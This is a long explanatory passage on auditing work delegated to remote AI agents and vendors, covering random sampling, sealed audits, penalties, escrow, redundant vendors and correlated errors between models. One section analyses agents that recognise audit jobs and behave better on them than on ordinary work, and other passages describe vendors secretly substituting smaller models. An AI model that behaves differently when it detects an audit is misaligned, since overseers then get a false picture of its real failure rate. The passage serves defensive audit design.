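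An overall error rate can also hide a group with far worse results. In one of deVadoss's simulations, a system fails in 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of the total, and in 2% of all other cases, so the overall rate is about 2.1%. With a limit of 5%, an audit of 400 cases passes the system 85% of the time, because on average only four cases come from the group. An auditor who wants to test the group separately needs 312 cases from it, and a sample drawn from all cases would have to contain about 31,200 to include that many.

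If the auditor knows which group to examine, it can draw the 312 cases directly from that group. For instance, the purchasing agent could check a few suppliers from every country. It could also run extra checks on rows that look odd, such as those missing a phone number.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, measured how much such targeting helps a client audit a model trained by an outside vendor. Their system ranks the training steps by how unusual they look and samples more from the top of the list. When the vendor had used the wrong learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at some steps, targeting cut audit time by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When the vendor had skipped steps, the faults didn't look unusual, and the audit took 38% longer than with a purely random sample. Xia and colleagues chose the sample sizes using the locations of the faults, which a real client wouldn't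 know. Targeted checks work best alongside a random sample, since a dishonest vendor will try to make its faults look normal.

### Choosing the rows after delivery

All the formulas assume that a bad row is as likely to enter the sample as a good one. If the purchasing agent checks the first 100 rows, a vendor can prepare those carefully and neglect the rest. Picking rows by eye is little better, because a person tends to choose familiar companies that are easy to look up, which the remote agent probably found easy too.

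The choice of rows must also be unpredictable. A computer that starts from the same seed (the number from which it generates its "random" choices) will select the same rows every time, so a vendor that has been through one audit could prepare for the next. For a single table, the purchasing agent can use its computer's secure random numbers and keep the choice private.

The purchasing agent should draw the sample only after the vendor can no longer change the work. An A2A artifact helps because it belongs to a finished task, but if it links to an online database, the data there could still change. The agent should therefore save its own copy before choosing the rows. Jin and colleagues also prefer to start checking after the work is complete, because a vendor that can observe early checks may learn which parts are less likely to be checked.

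Sometimes the vendor also needs protection, since a client could hunt for the worst rows and pretend that it had drawn them at random. ReplayAudit's design deals with this by using a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals:

1. The vendor seals its records by sending a hash of them.
2. Both sides wait for the next number from the beacon.
3. The auditor combines that number with the hash, and the result determines which records to check.

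Neither side can influence the choice, and both can repeat the calculation. The working prototype used the auditor's own random numbers instead of a beacon.

A corrected table needs a new sample, just as a corrected patch needs new hidden tests. If 20 rows in a table of 1,000 are wrong, a random sample of 100 will include two of them on average. A vendor that fixes only those two will pass a repeat of the same checks with 18 wrong rows still in the table.

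### Audits that the agent can recognise

An auditor can choose the sample after delivery when the work is a finished table. Some remote agents instead handle a steady stream of small jobs, such as answering suppliers' emails, and an auditor may send them test jobs. An agent that recognises a test can take more care with it than with ordinary work.

deVadoss describes the effect with a simple formula. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *r* the probability that the agent recognises a test, and ε the share of its usual failures that it avoids when it does. Then

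failure rate in the audit = *p*(1 − *r*ε)

Suppose an agent fails in 5% of ordinary jobs, recognises 80% of tests, and on those avoids 90% of the failures it would otherwise have made. The auditor sees a failure rate of 0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 1.4%. A larger audit would estimate that 1.4% more precisely but would not reveal the true 5%. Under the earlier rule of at most 11 failures in 400 cases, an agent with a true failure rate of 5% should pass no more than 2.5% of the time, but this one would pass about 99% of the time.

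The auditor can try to disguise its tests as ordinary requests. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) use test requests to audit a registry of AI agents. They advise auditors to use the same software as ordinary users, avoid special accounts, and copy the timing and variety of normal requests. Their formula for the chance of detection has the same form as the one for imperfect checks. It holds only as long as the tests pass for ordinary requests.

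deVadoss's sealed audit avoids special tests altogether, because the auditor checks a random sample of real jobs:

1. Before the work begins, the auditor randomly chooses, say, 400 of the next 10,000 jobs. It publishes a hash of the list combined with a secret random number.
2. The agent does all 10,000 jobs. The hash doesn't reveal which ones the auditor chose.
3. Someone independent of the vendor grades the 400 results.
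4. The auditor publishes the list and the secret number, so that anyone can confirm that they match the hash.

The agent can't take extra care with the chosen jobs because it doesn't know which they are, so the sample reflects its ordinary work. The auditor can't replace the list of jobs after seeing the results either. Suppose the true failure rate is 6% and the limit is 5%. deVadoss calculates that a sealed audit of 400 jobs wrongly passes the agent 0.2% of the time. If the agent can avoid 60% of its failures on the tests it recognises, it passes 8.7% of the time when it recognises half of the tests and 74% when it recognises all of them.

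These figures come from calculations and simulations, and all of deVadoss's evidence is synthetic. He tested no language model or working system, so his results don't show how often real agents recognise audits or how much better they then behave. The sealed audit also requires that the agent cannot detect the grading while it works and that the vendor does not control the grader. Grading real jobs can also be expensive, unlike grading test questions with known answers.

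### Spot checks on many workers

Volunteer computing projects faced a similar problem in the late 1990s. SETI@home, for example, divided radio telescope recordings among hundreds of thousands of strangers' home computers, any of which could return false results. In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta examined a system that rechecks each result with probability *q*. When it finds a false result, it discards everything that computer has returned, has other computers redo the work, and bars the offending computer from the project.

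Discarding the earlier results matters because it makes heavy cheating self-defeating. A saboteur that falsifies a share *s* of its *n* results escapes every check with probability of about e^(−*qsn*), where e is about 2.718. Falsifying more results does more damage if the saboteur escapes, but makes escape less likely. The expected damage is greatest when *s* = 1/(*qn*). If a share *f* of the workers are saboteurs, the share of accepted results that are false is at most about

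(1 / (*qn*e)) × *f* / (1 − *f*)

If 5% of workers are saboteurs, each worker returns 50 results, and each job has a 10% chance of a check, a saboteur does best by falsifying one result in five. The final error rate is then at most about 0.4%, compared with 5% if saboteurs falsified everything and nobody checked. The checks make the computation about 11% slower. If each worker returned 500 results, the bound would fall to 0.04%, because every extra job is another chance to catch a saboteur before the project accepts its work.

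These results hold only if the project can keep a caught worker out. If a saboteur can leave after *l* jobs and return under a new name, the bound becomes about *f*/(*ql*). With *f* at 5% and *q* at 10% as before, changing names every ten jobs raises the bound back to 5%, so the checks are no longer guaranteed to reduce errors. A remote agent's vendor could do the same by publishing a new agent card under another company's name, so barring a vendor is a useful penalty only if the delegator can tell who is behind the new card.

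## When the chance of an audit deters bad work

A vendor that cuts corners usually just wants to save money, whereas a saboteur wants the project to fail. With such a vendor, the delegator doesn't have to catch every bad delivery. It can audit a few at random and set a penalty large enough that cutting corners loses money on average.

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of his article, assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. For someone who cares only about average profit, an offence is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the probability of punishment multiplied by the size of the punishment.

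Suppose the vendor of the supplier table charges $1,000 and can save $300 by copying expiry dates from an old list. The purchasing agent audits one table in five, and an audit exposes the copied dates 80% of the time, so the chance of getting caught is 16%. If the vendor risks only its $1,000 payment, its expected loss is $160, which is less than the $300 it saves. To deter the vendor, the penalty would have to be at least $1,875, or the purchasing agent would have to audit at least 37.5% of the tables.

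In Becker's model, such a vendor responds only to the expected fine, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Audits cost money, so rare audits with huge fines look like the cheapest policy. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this by training a small language model that lost reward when an audit showed that its answers were worse than their scores suggested. They kept the expected fine constant. When they audited 2% of answers and imposed a large fine, judges preferred the trained model to its starting version 67.2% of the time, barely more than the 66.6% without audits. When they audited 20% and imposed a fine one tenth as large, the figure was 71.4%. This is probably partly because rare, huge fines make training erratic, a problem that wouldn't apply to a company weighing up a contract.

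### Holding back a vendor's earnings

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, build on Becker's condition in their design for the Open Inference Market, where owners of idle graphics cards run language models for strangers. A worker, meaning the owner of a card, could cheat by running a smaller model than the customer ordered. Repeating the computation can expose this but costs about as much as the original job, so the market can afford it only occasionally. A job goes as follows:

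1. A signed order fixes the model, settings and price. It also names a future public random number that will decide whether the job gets an audit.
2. The worker returns the output and signs a receipt, which goes into a public log.
3. The random number appears. Anyone can combine it with the receipt to see whether the draw selected the job.
4. An auditor repeats each selected job and compares the outputs.
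5. The market holds every payment for a fixed period, such as seven days. If an audit confirms cheating, the worker loses all its unpaid earnings and any bond (a deposit it made on joining), and the market shuts out that identity.

Let *p* be the probability of an audit, *d* the detection rate, *B* the bond, *E* the worker's unpaid earnings and *g* the gain from cheating on one job. Cheating doesn't pay if

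*p* · *d* · (*B* + *E*) ≥ *g*

Each dishonest job brings in *g* and, with probability *pd*, costs the worker *B* + *E*. If the condition holds for every job, no dishonest job has a positive expected profit, so the worker can't gain by mixing honest and dishonest jobs or by choosing when to cheat.

Now suppose a worker earns *r* per job, does *n* jobs a day and waits *W* days for payment. Its unpaid earnings settle at *E* = *rnW*. Lin and Zhang assume that cheating gains at most the price of the job, because honest work is profitable only if it costs less than that. With no bond and *g* = *r*, the condition becomes *p* ≥ 1/(*dnW*). The expected number of audits a day is *p* times *n*, so the minimum is

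audits per day = 1 / (*dW*)

With *d* = 0.9 and *W* = 7, this is about 0.16. Lin and Zhang double it for safety, which gives 0.32, or roughly one repeated job every three days.

The number of jobs cancels out because a busier worker has more to lose. A worker that does 200 jobs a day has 1,400 payments at stake, and the market audits one job in 630. At 20,000 jobs a day, 140,000 payments are at stake, so one audit in 63,000 jobs is enough. Cheating on a smaller share of jobs delays detection but doesn't help the worker. At the doubled rate, the worker still cheats on an average of three and a half days' worth of jobs before an audit exposes it, and then loses seven days' earnings.

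A new worker has no unpaid earnings, so the market audits almost every job at first and then audits less often. At 200 jobs a day, the market repeats about 16 jobs over the first week. The bond can be as low as a ninth of one payment.

These results come from a calculation. A live network called BeeNet already holds earnings for seven days and repeats some jobs, according to its operator. Lin and Zhang sent it only 32 requests, which can't show whether the threat of audits makes its workers more honest.

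The worker must also forfeit its whole stake when an audit exposes its cheating. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) examines systems in which a provider deposits a stake and forfeits only part of it each time it is caught. If it loses a fifth each time, a stake of $100 shrinks to $80 and then to $64, so each later penalty is smaller, while the saving from cheating stays the same. A penalty that only just deters the first offence therefore won't deter later ones, a problem that forfeiting the whole stake removes. Shang and colleagues calculated that, under the rules of three existing systems, a provider could raise its profit by 1.5% to 8% by exploiting the shrinking penalties.

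Deterrence can also weaken the auditor's reason to audit, as Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. Suppose an audit costs the purchasing agent $25 and catching a bad table is worth $500. Auditing then pays only if more than 5% of tables are bad. Once penalties push the share below 5%, the agent saves money by stopping its audits, and vendors can start cheating again. A larger penalty doesn't change that threshold. The Open Inference Market avoids this problem by publishing the audit rate and letting anyone repeat the draw, so an operator can't skip audits unnoticed.

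### How false accusations limit the audits

Audits also threaten honest workers, because the auditor may mistake an honest job for a dishonest one. Let *f* be the false-flag rate, the probability that this happens in an audit. An honest worker then loses its unpaid earnings *npf* times a day on average. Its daily income is *nr*, so the share it loses is *pfE*/*r*. If honest workers will put up with losing at most a share *ε*, then

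*p* ≤ *εr* / (*fE*)

Deterrence without a bond requires *p* ≥ *g*/(*dE*). Both conditions can hold only if

*f* / *d* ≤ *ε* / (*g*/*r*)

With a tolerated loss of 1%, a gain equal to the full price and *d* = 0.9, the false-flag rate can be at most 0.9%. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, the market can choose any audit rate from the minimum to nine times the minimum, but at 1% no audit rate works. Holding payments for longer doesn't raise the 0.9% limit, because *E* cancels out. Larger unpaid earnings allow fewer audits but make each false accusation more expensive.

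Some of the checks described earlier are too inaccurate to justify a penalty after a single test. The fingerprint test for model substitution flagged 3% of honest services and 95% of dishonest ones, so the ratio of false alarms to detections, *f*/*d*, is about 3.2%. If vendors forfeited their earnings after one such test, deterring a gain equal to the full price would cost honest vendors at least 3.2% of their income. Requiring a second failed test before any penalty would help a lot. If the two tests' errors were independent, both would flag an honest vendor 0.09% of the time and a dishonest one 90% of the time, lowering the ratio to 0.1%. Appeals and human review can also reduce wrongful penalties.

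### Escrow, bonds and dispute periods

A vendor's earnings can be withheld only if someone else is holding them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes two ways clients pay agents through the payment system x402. The money goes either straight to the agent's wallet, which leaves nothing to forfeit, or into escrow, an account that holds it until the job is settled.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, sets out a simple form of escrow. The client deposits the price and the vendor submits its work. An evaluator named at the start then either accepts the work, which releases the money to the vendor, or rejects it, which refunds the client. The client may be the evaluator, but an independent one protects the vendor better, because a dishonest client could reject good work and keep both the work and the money.

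If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the client can reclaim the money, whereas the vendor would get it under the dispute period that Tomašev and colleagues propose. If the two sides can't settle a dispute automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. The panel's error rates then determine *f* and *d*.

Basic escrow puts only one job's payment at risk, which was too little to deter the vendor in the $1,000 example. A vendor who also posts a bond has more to lose. Whoever challenges the work usually has to post a bond too, because otherwise a client could dispute every delivery in the hope of a refund. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a user who proves that an agent broke a promise is paid from money the provider has set aside, while a user who fails to prove it loses their bond to the provider.

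But a challenger's bond also discourages justified disputes. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) gives a formula for an outsider who earns the vendor's bond by winning. If the vendor's bond is *b*, the challenger's is *k* times as large, and inspecting the work costs *c*, a challenge pays only if the chance of winning is above

(*k* + *c*/*b*) / (1 + *k*)

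If the vendor and the challenger each post a $1,000 bond and an inspection costs $100, a delegator should challenge work when the chance that it is bad is above 55%. Lowering the challenger's bond to $100 reduces this threshold to 18%. If the delegator also gets back its $1,000 payment when a challenge succeeds, the threshold is 37% even with matching bonds. The challenger's bond should therefore be small when evidence is hard to get, or vendors will keep the money for work that is probably bad.

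### Applying the model to remote agents

An auditor can check a worker by repeating its computation if the worker runs a fixed model that always picks the most likely next word. When Lin and Zhang sent BeeNet 16 requests of this kind, each model they tried repeated its answer word for word. But an agent that researches suppliers on the web may return a different table each time, even if it works honestly, and the delegator usually can't run the vendor's agent. The auditor has to judge the quality of the result instead.

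For the supplier table, a spot check can be accurate enough if the contract allows for occasional mistakes. Suppose careful work leaves 5 bad rows in 1,000 and careless work leaves 50, and the vendor forfeits its money only if a random sample of 100 rows contains at least three bad ones. This rule penalises 0.8% of the careful tables and 89% of the careless ones, so *f*/*d* is just under 1%. If careful work left 10 bad rows, though, the rule would penalise 6.9% of careful tables, which is far too many.

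An open-ended report has no rows to count, and Tomašev and colleagues note that people can disagree about subjective work even with precise criteria. METR's maintainers refused 32% of human patches that their projects had once accepted. If judges wrongly flagged honest work that often, and cheating saved a vendor 20% of the price, audits would have to cost honest vendors at least 6.4% of their income to deter cheating. A delegator can still refuse to pay for a bad report, but it shouldn't seize a vendor's other earnings on one reviewer's opinion.

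Keeping audits rare also requires a steady stream of jobs. A manufacturer that orders one table a month has only one unpaid fee to withhold. To deter a vendor that can save 30% of the price by doing bad work, it would have to audit a third of its orders, even if audits caught bad work 90% of the time. A marketplace could hold the vendor's earnings from many clients and split the cost of audits among them.

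Careless vendors may not know that their work is bad. A penalty can't make them withhold errors they haven't noticed, but it can give them a reason to look. Suppose a vendor could spend $50 checking each table and so reduce the chance of a bad one from 20% to 5%. If the purchasing agent catches 16% of bad tables, the check pays for itself only when the penalty is above about $2,080. A vendor that wrongly believes only 5% of its tables are bad before any check will see even less reason to check.

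The penalty also has to reach someone who responds to it. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of AI agents in which an offender gained 80 points for an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Victims reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points, less than the gain. One agent, whose instructions encouraged conflict, received 54 of the 57 penalties and kept offending. The experiment used one model and few runs, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues reasonably conclude that deterrence may have to work through the companies that run agents. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models nearly always chose the most profitable report when they saw the expected payoff of each option. They chose the truthful report much less often when they had to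 work out from the audit rules that it was the most profitable.

A contract may cap the vendor's liability well below the harm that bad work can cause. Suppose a fraudulent entry would cost the manufacturer a $50,000 deposit, but the vendor is liable for only $1,000. A $200 check that removes a 1% risk of this loss saves the manufacturer $500 on average but reduces the vendor's expected liability by at most $10, so the vendor has little reason to run it. Deloitte refunded about 22% of its fee after the false references came to light. Raising the cap helps only up to the amount the vendor can pay.

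The vendor's gain may also exceed the cost it saves. A competitor might offer $20,000 for the manufacturer's confidential supplier list, and no check of the table would reveal the sale. The detection rate is then zero, so no penalty makes the condition hold. Lin and Zhang recognise this problem and at first give outside workers only jobs whose customers have agreed to let the workers read the data.

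A caught vendor can return under a new name, but in the Open Inference Market it starts again with frequent audits and no unpaid earnings. Cheating therefore stays unprofitable, though the market has to pay for the extra audits each time a vendor returns. A delegator that places a single order with an unknown vendor has no earlier earnings to hold back, so it needs the vendor to post a bond before the work starts that is large enough to deter cheating on that order.

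## Sending the same task to several vendors

Comparing a supplier table with another vendor's might show the purchasing agent which rows are wrong. A bond doesn't do this, though it gives an unknown vendor a reason to work carefully. In redundant delegation, a delegator gives the same task to several vendors and compares their results. It can accept the majority answer for each item, or look more closely at any item on which the vendors disagree.

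### Letting the majority decide

The argument for voting dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem. Suppose three vendors each report whether a supplier's certificate is still valid, and each is independently right 90% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time. With five vendors this rises to 99.1%, and it approaches 100% as the number of vendors grows.

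The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the premises. The question must have two possible answers, and every voter must have the same chance of being right, above one half. The voters must also be independent, so that knowing one was right makes it no more likely that another was. If three independent vendors were each right 40% of the time, their majority would be right 35% of the time.

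Vendors that never communicate can still fail this last condition, because they may read the same out-of-date register or find the same certificates confusing. Suppose each vendor is correct on 95% of easy certificates but only 45% of confusing ones, and one certificate in ten is confusing. Each vendor is then correct on 90% overall. A majority of three is correct on about 99.3% of the easy certificates and 42.5% of the confusing ones, or 93.6% overall. Adding more vendors raises this to at most 94%, with five, and a very large panel falls back to 90% because it gets nearly every confusing certificate wrong.

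### Disagreement as an alarm

If two independent vendors are each right 90% of the time, both are right on 81% of the certificates, both are wrong on 1%, and they disagree on the other 18%. If the purchasing agent investigates every disagreement and always finds the right answer, 1% of the certificates end up wrong, compared with 2.8% under three-way voting. The agent pays one fewer vendor but has to investigate 18% of the certificates.

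Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, makes the same comparison for safety software. If 90% of programs are free of faults, a voting trio is safe 97% of the time, and a pair that shuts down when its members disagree is safe 99% of the time. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early systems like the pair. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Both systems had a safe fallback, so neither had to determine which program was right. The purchasing agent has one too if it can leave a disputed supplier off the shortlist.

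Agreement between vendors is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because they can make the same mistake. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project in which a second model, tried for cost reasons, disagreed with the usual one and exposed a wrong translation that the project had already accepted. If the second model had made the same mistake, nobody would have looked. Shared mistakes like this may be common. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) therefore uses disagreements between two models to decide what people should review, but doesn't let agreement close a case.

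A delegator with its own language model can get a warning of possible errors more cheaply than by hiring a second vendor. It runs the vendor's answer through its model and measures how improbable the words are under that model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes sending an answer to a stronger checker only if this improbability is high.

### Comparing what the vendors return

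Condorcet's voters choose between two answers, but remote agents return artifacts. Dates, numbers and labels are easy to compare once they are in the same format, but the purchasing agent should compare whole rows. Voting on each field separately can produce a row that no vendor returned, such as one company's registration number beside the address of another company with the same name. Bishop describes a similar problem with railway signals. It may be equally safe to hold either of two trains, but a system that votes signal by signal could mix the two plans.

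The purchasing agent also has to give the vendors the same rows to fill in. Two vendors that each search for 1,000 suppliers may return accurate tables with few companies in common. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave one commercial research agent the same prompt ten times and measured the overlap between two runs as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both. The median was about 0.12 for the organisations and other entities named, and just over 0.01 for the citations. Two lists of 100 names with an overlap of 0.12 share only about 21 names. To avoid this problem, the purchasing agent could settle on a list of companies first and then ask both vendors to look up the same details for each.

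A delegator can compare programs by running them on the same inputs, even if their code looks different. In one experiment that Bishop reviews, engineers examined all three programs whenever the outputs differed, and found 31 of 33 faults. Another experiment counted a fault as found only if a majority outvoted the faulty program, and found 18 of 27. The experiments used different programs, so voting may not explain the whole gap. But if two of three programs share a fault, majority voting rejects the correct program, while engineers who examine all three can discover that it was right.

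Reports are harder to compare, because two good ones may answer different parts of the question. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two reports on Japan's elderly consumers, one estimating total demand and the other describing groups of customers. Its method breaks each report into claims linked to passages, finds differences that matter to the question, and checks important claims against outside sources. It agreed with human judges on 69 of 80 pairs about which report was better or whether they were tied. This result shows how well the method predicts people's preferences, but people may not prefer the more accurate report.

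Conclusions are easier to compare if the delegator asks every vendor the same specific questions. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), for six papers, runs with different AI models reached the same reading of a published conclusion by independent routes. Such agreement is more reassuring than two identical analyses, which could contain the same mistake.

If the task is to run a fixed program, the delegator can settle a disagreement without repeating the whole job. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, apply this idea to training and running AI models:

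1. Two providers do the same computation. If their results differ, each sends hashes of its intermediate results at, say, 20 points.
2. A referee, who may be the client, finds the first point where the hashes differ.
3. The providers repeat the stretch just before that point and send hashes at closer intervals, until the dispute concerns a single operation.
4. The referee performs that operation itself and rejects any provider whose result is wrong.

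The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, even if most are dishonest. If all of them return the same false result, no dispute arises. The method at least doubles the computation, but Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times that of one run, compared with at least 10,000 times for the cryptographic proofs available in early 2025. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that a related protocol is in commercial use. Honest providers must get identical results down to the last bit, so Verde fixes the order in which their chips do arithmetic. An agent that searches the web for suppliers doesn't follow a fixed sequence of steps like this.

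### N-version programming

Software engineers tried giving the same task to several teams long before AI agents existed. In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, each team writes its own version of a program from the same specification without consulting the others. The finished system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. This works well if the teams make different mistakes, and in 1986 Knight and Leveson published a large test of that assumption.

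Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

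To test independence, they counted coincident failures, meaning inputs on which at least two programs failed. Let *P*₀ be the probability that no program fails on a random input, and *P*₁ the probability that exactly one does. Both follow from the programs' individual failure rates if failures are independent. Then

expected coincident failures = 1,000,000 × (1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁)

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) estimates that if the students' programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on 127 of the inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student had checked for only one of these angles.

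Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Bishop says one dispute was over the use of students instead of professionals. He thinks later work supports the main result, but that the program used in the experiment may be close to a worst case. The program joins many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition shows only when all the others are false. This happens on the same inputs in every version, so even unrelated errors appear together.

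### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The agents ran 23 models between them, and each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Ron and colleagues then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs. The table compares the results with those from 1986, using averages that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from the older data in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*.

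| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Coincident failures expected | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Mean failures of a single program | 698 | 387 |
| Mean failures of three programs that vote | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often on average than the students', but voting helped them less. It cut the mean number of failures by a factor of 19 for the students and 3 for the agents. If failures had been independent, voting would have reduced the means to about 1 for the students and 0.3 for the agents.

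Even the threefold improvement comes largely from one bad program. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, and two better programs can usually outvote it. Without it, the programs would have averaged 173 failures each instead of 387.

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The majority was never wrong in 11,844 of them (68%), whereas 56% of single programs were never wrong. But the worst groups failed 419 times because their members shared a mistake. Changing the agent or the programming language often didn't help. Of the 158 pairs from different agents in which both programs sometimes failed, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

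The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the acceptance tests were unlikely to catch it.

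### When the order is unclear

The delegator can also cause shared errors. Suppose the purchasing agent asks for each supplier's "address" but means the factory's address. If one vendor returns the factory and another returns the head office, the disagreement shows that the order was unclear. But if every vendor returns the head office, they agree on an answer the manufacturer can't use.

Ordinary testing removes specification errors less reliably than it removes coding mistakes. In one N-version experiment that Bishop reviews, problems with the specification caused 12 of the 104 initial faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another, experienced teams in three countries made no design errors that comparison tests could detect, and all their faults came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification.

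It is less certain that ambiguity explains the interceptor results. Knight and Leveson had revised the specification after an earlier experiment and thought it caused none of the shared faults. Ron and colleagues, however, blame weaknesses in the specification for most errors, and they found a rule about angles that two readers could interpret differently in borderline cases. But the circle mistake, which caused most of the coincident failures, looks like a simple error in geometry.

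Clear instructions don't make failures independent either. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 224 programming-contest problems, each with a precise description and one correct behaviour. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. On average, a single remaining solution had an 88% chance of passing every other test. Voting among three solutions raised this to 90%, and among five to 91%.

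These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all three solutions came from the same model, the share was 27%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt barely helped. The strongest pair of models reached 97%, while GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reached 98% alone. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise testing the best single model before paying for several. Their models were well behind the best of late 2026, so newer models may give different percentages.

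A delegator can prevent some shared misunderstandings by sending each clarification to every vendor. In later N-version projects, a coordinator sent every correction of the specification to all the teams. Similarly, when a remote agent pauses an A2A task to ask what "address" means, the purchasing agent could send its answer to all the vendors, since the others may have guessed.

### What another vendor costs

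Three vendors charge about three times as much as one, and somebody has to investigate their disagreements. Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming with human teams. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports Lui Sha's conclusion that, on a fixed budget, one reliable program is almost always better than three that vote. Littlewood and colleagues found no general rule for how the advantage of voting changes as programs become more reliable. When they removed the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's data, the advantage mostly grew, but in data from another experiment it tended to shrink as the programs became more reliable.

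Every extra vendor also receives the data sent with the order. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the manufacturer's confidential supplier list, sending it to three vendors raises the risk of a leak to almost 6%. The purchasing agent can often avoid this added risk by sending less data. A vendor that only looks up details for a fixed list of companies doesn't need the confidential list, because the purchasing agent can remove the current suppliers itself.

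The delegator may also pay for the same model twice. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two organisations can have separate staff, management and finances but license the same model, and so share its blind spots. Two vendors might even subcontract to the same remote agent. Even different models may have been trained on much the same public data. Before placing a second order, the delegator should ask which model and data sources each vendor uses, and ask for attestation if the answer matters enough.

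### A second vendor or a deeper check

The choice depends on how many errors the vendors share and how much it costs to find the truth directly. Suppose two vendors process the same 1,000 rows and each gets 20 wrong, with 10 of the errors identical in both tables. Comparing the tables produces 20 disagreements, 10 from each vendor's separate errors. Investigating them removes 10 of the 20 errors in the first vendor's table and leaves the 10 shared ones. In the terms used for spot checks, comparison with the second vendor's table has a detection rate of 50%.

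If the second vendor charges $1,000 and each investigation costs $1, the comparison costs $1,020. It would be cheaper for the purchasing agent to forgo the second vendor and look up every row in the register for $1,000, which would find all 20 errors if the register is right.

Now suppose the only reliable check is a $20 phone call to the body that issued the certificate. The second vendor and the 20 investigations cost $1,400 and remove 10 errors. The same money would pay for calls about 70 random rows, which would find only one or two errors on average. The second vendor is the better choice in this case because its results show the purchasing agent which rows to call about.

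The purchasing agent can also start by sending the second vendor only a random sample of 100 rows. It then checks by phone the rows where the vendors disagree and a few where they agree. If the agreed rows contain errors, the vendors probably share a source of error, and the rest of the second vendor's budget would be better spent on phone calls.

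## Why models from different vendors make the same mistakes

Two vendors that run different models and never communicate can still return the same wrong row. Different models have correlated errors when they get the same items wrong more often than chance would produce. The more often this happens, the less the purchasing agent learns from a second vendor, a larger panel or an AI judge.

### Measuring shared errors

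One measure is how often two models gave the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong. If each question has four options, two models that picked among the three wrong ones at random would match a third of the time. This measure doesn't show how often both models get the same question wrong.

The correlation of their error records does. An error record has a 1 for each item the model got wrong and a 0 for each item it got right. If two models have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and both are wrong on a share *j* of the items, then

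φ = (*j* − *e*₁*e*₂) / √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

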